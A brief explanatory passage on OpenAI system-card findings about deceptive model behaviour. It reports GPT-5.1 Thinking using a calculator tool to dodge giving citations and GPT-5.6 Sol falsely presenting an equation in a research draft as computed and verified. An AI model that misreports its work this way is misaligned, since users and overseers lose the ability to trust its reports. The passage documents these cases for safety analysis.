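OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.4 Thinking would use a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, a behavior it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking and classifies as deceptive. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a more direct false claim, made in a simulation based on the company's internal use. GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to falsely present an equation as computed and verified. OpenAI lists this among its examples of misaligned behavior. The example shows that the problem persists in a recent model, but not how often it occurs.
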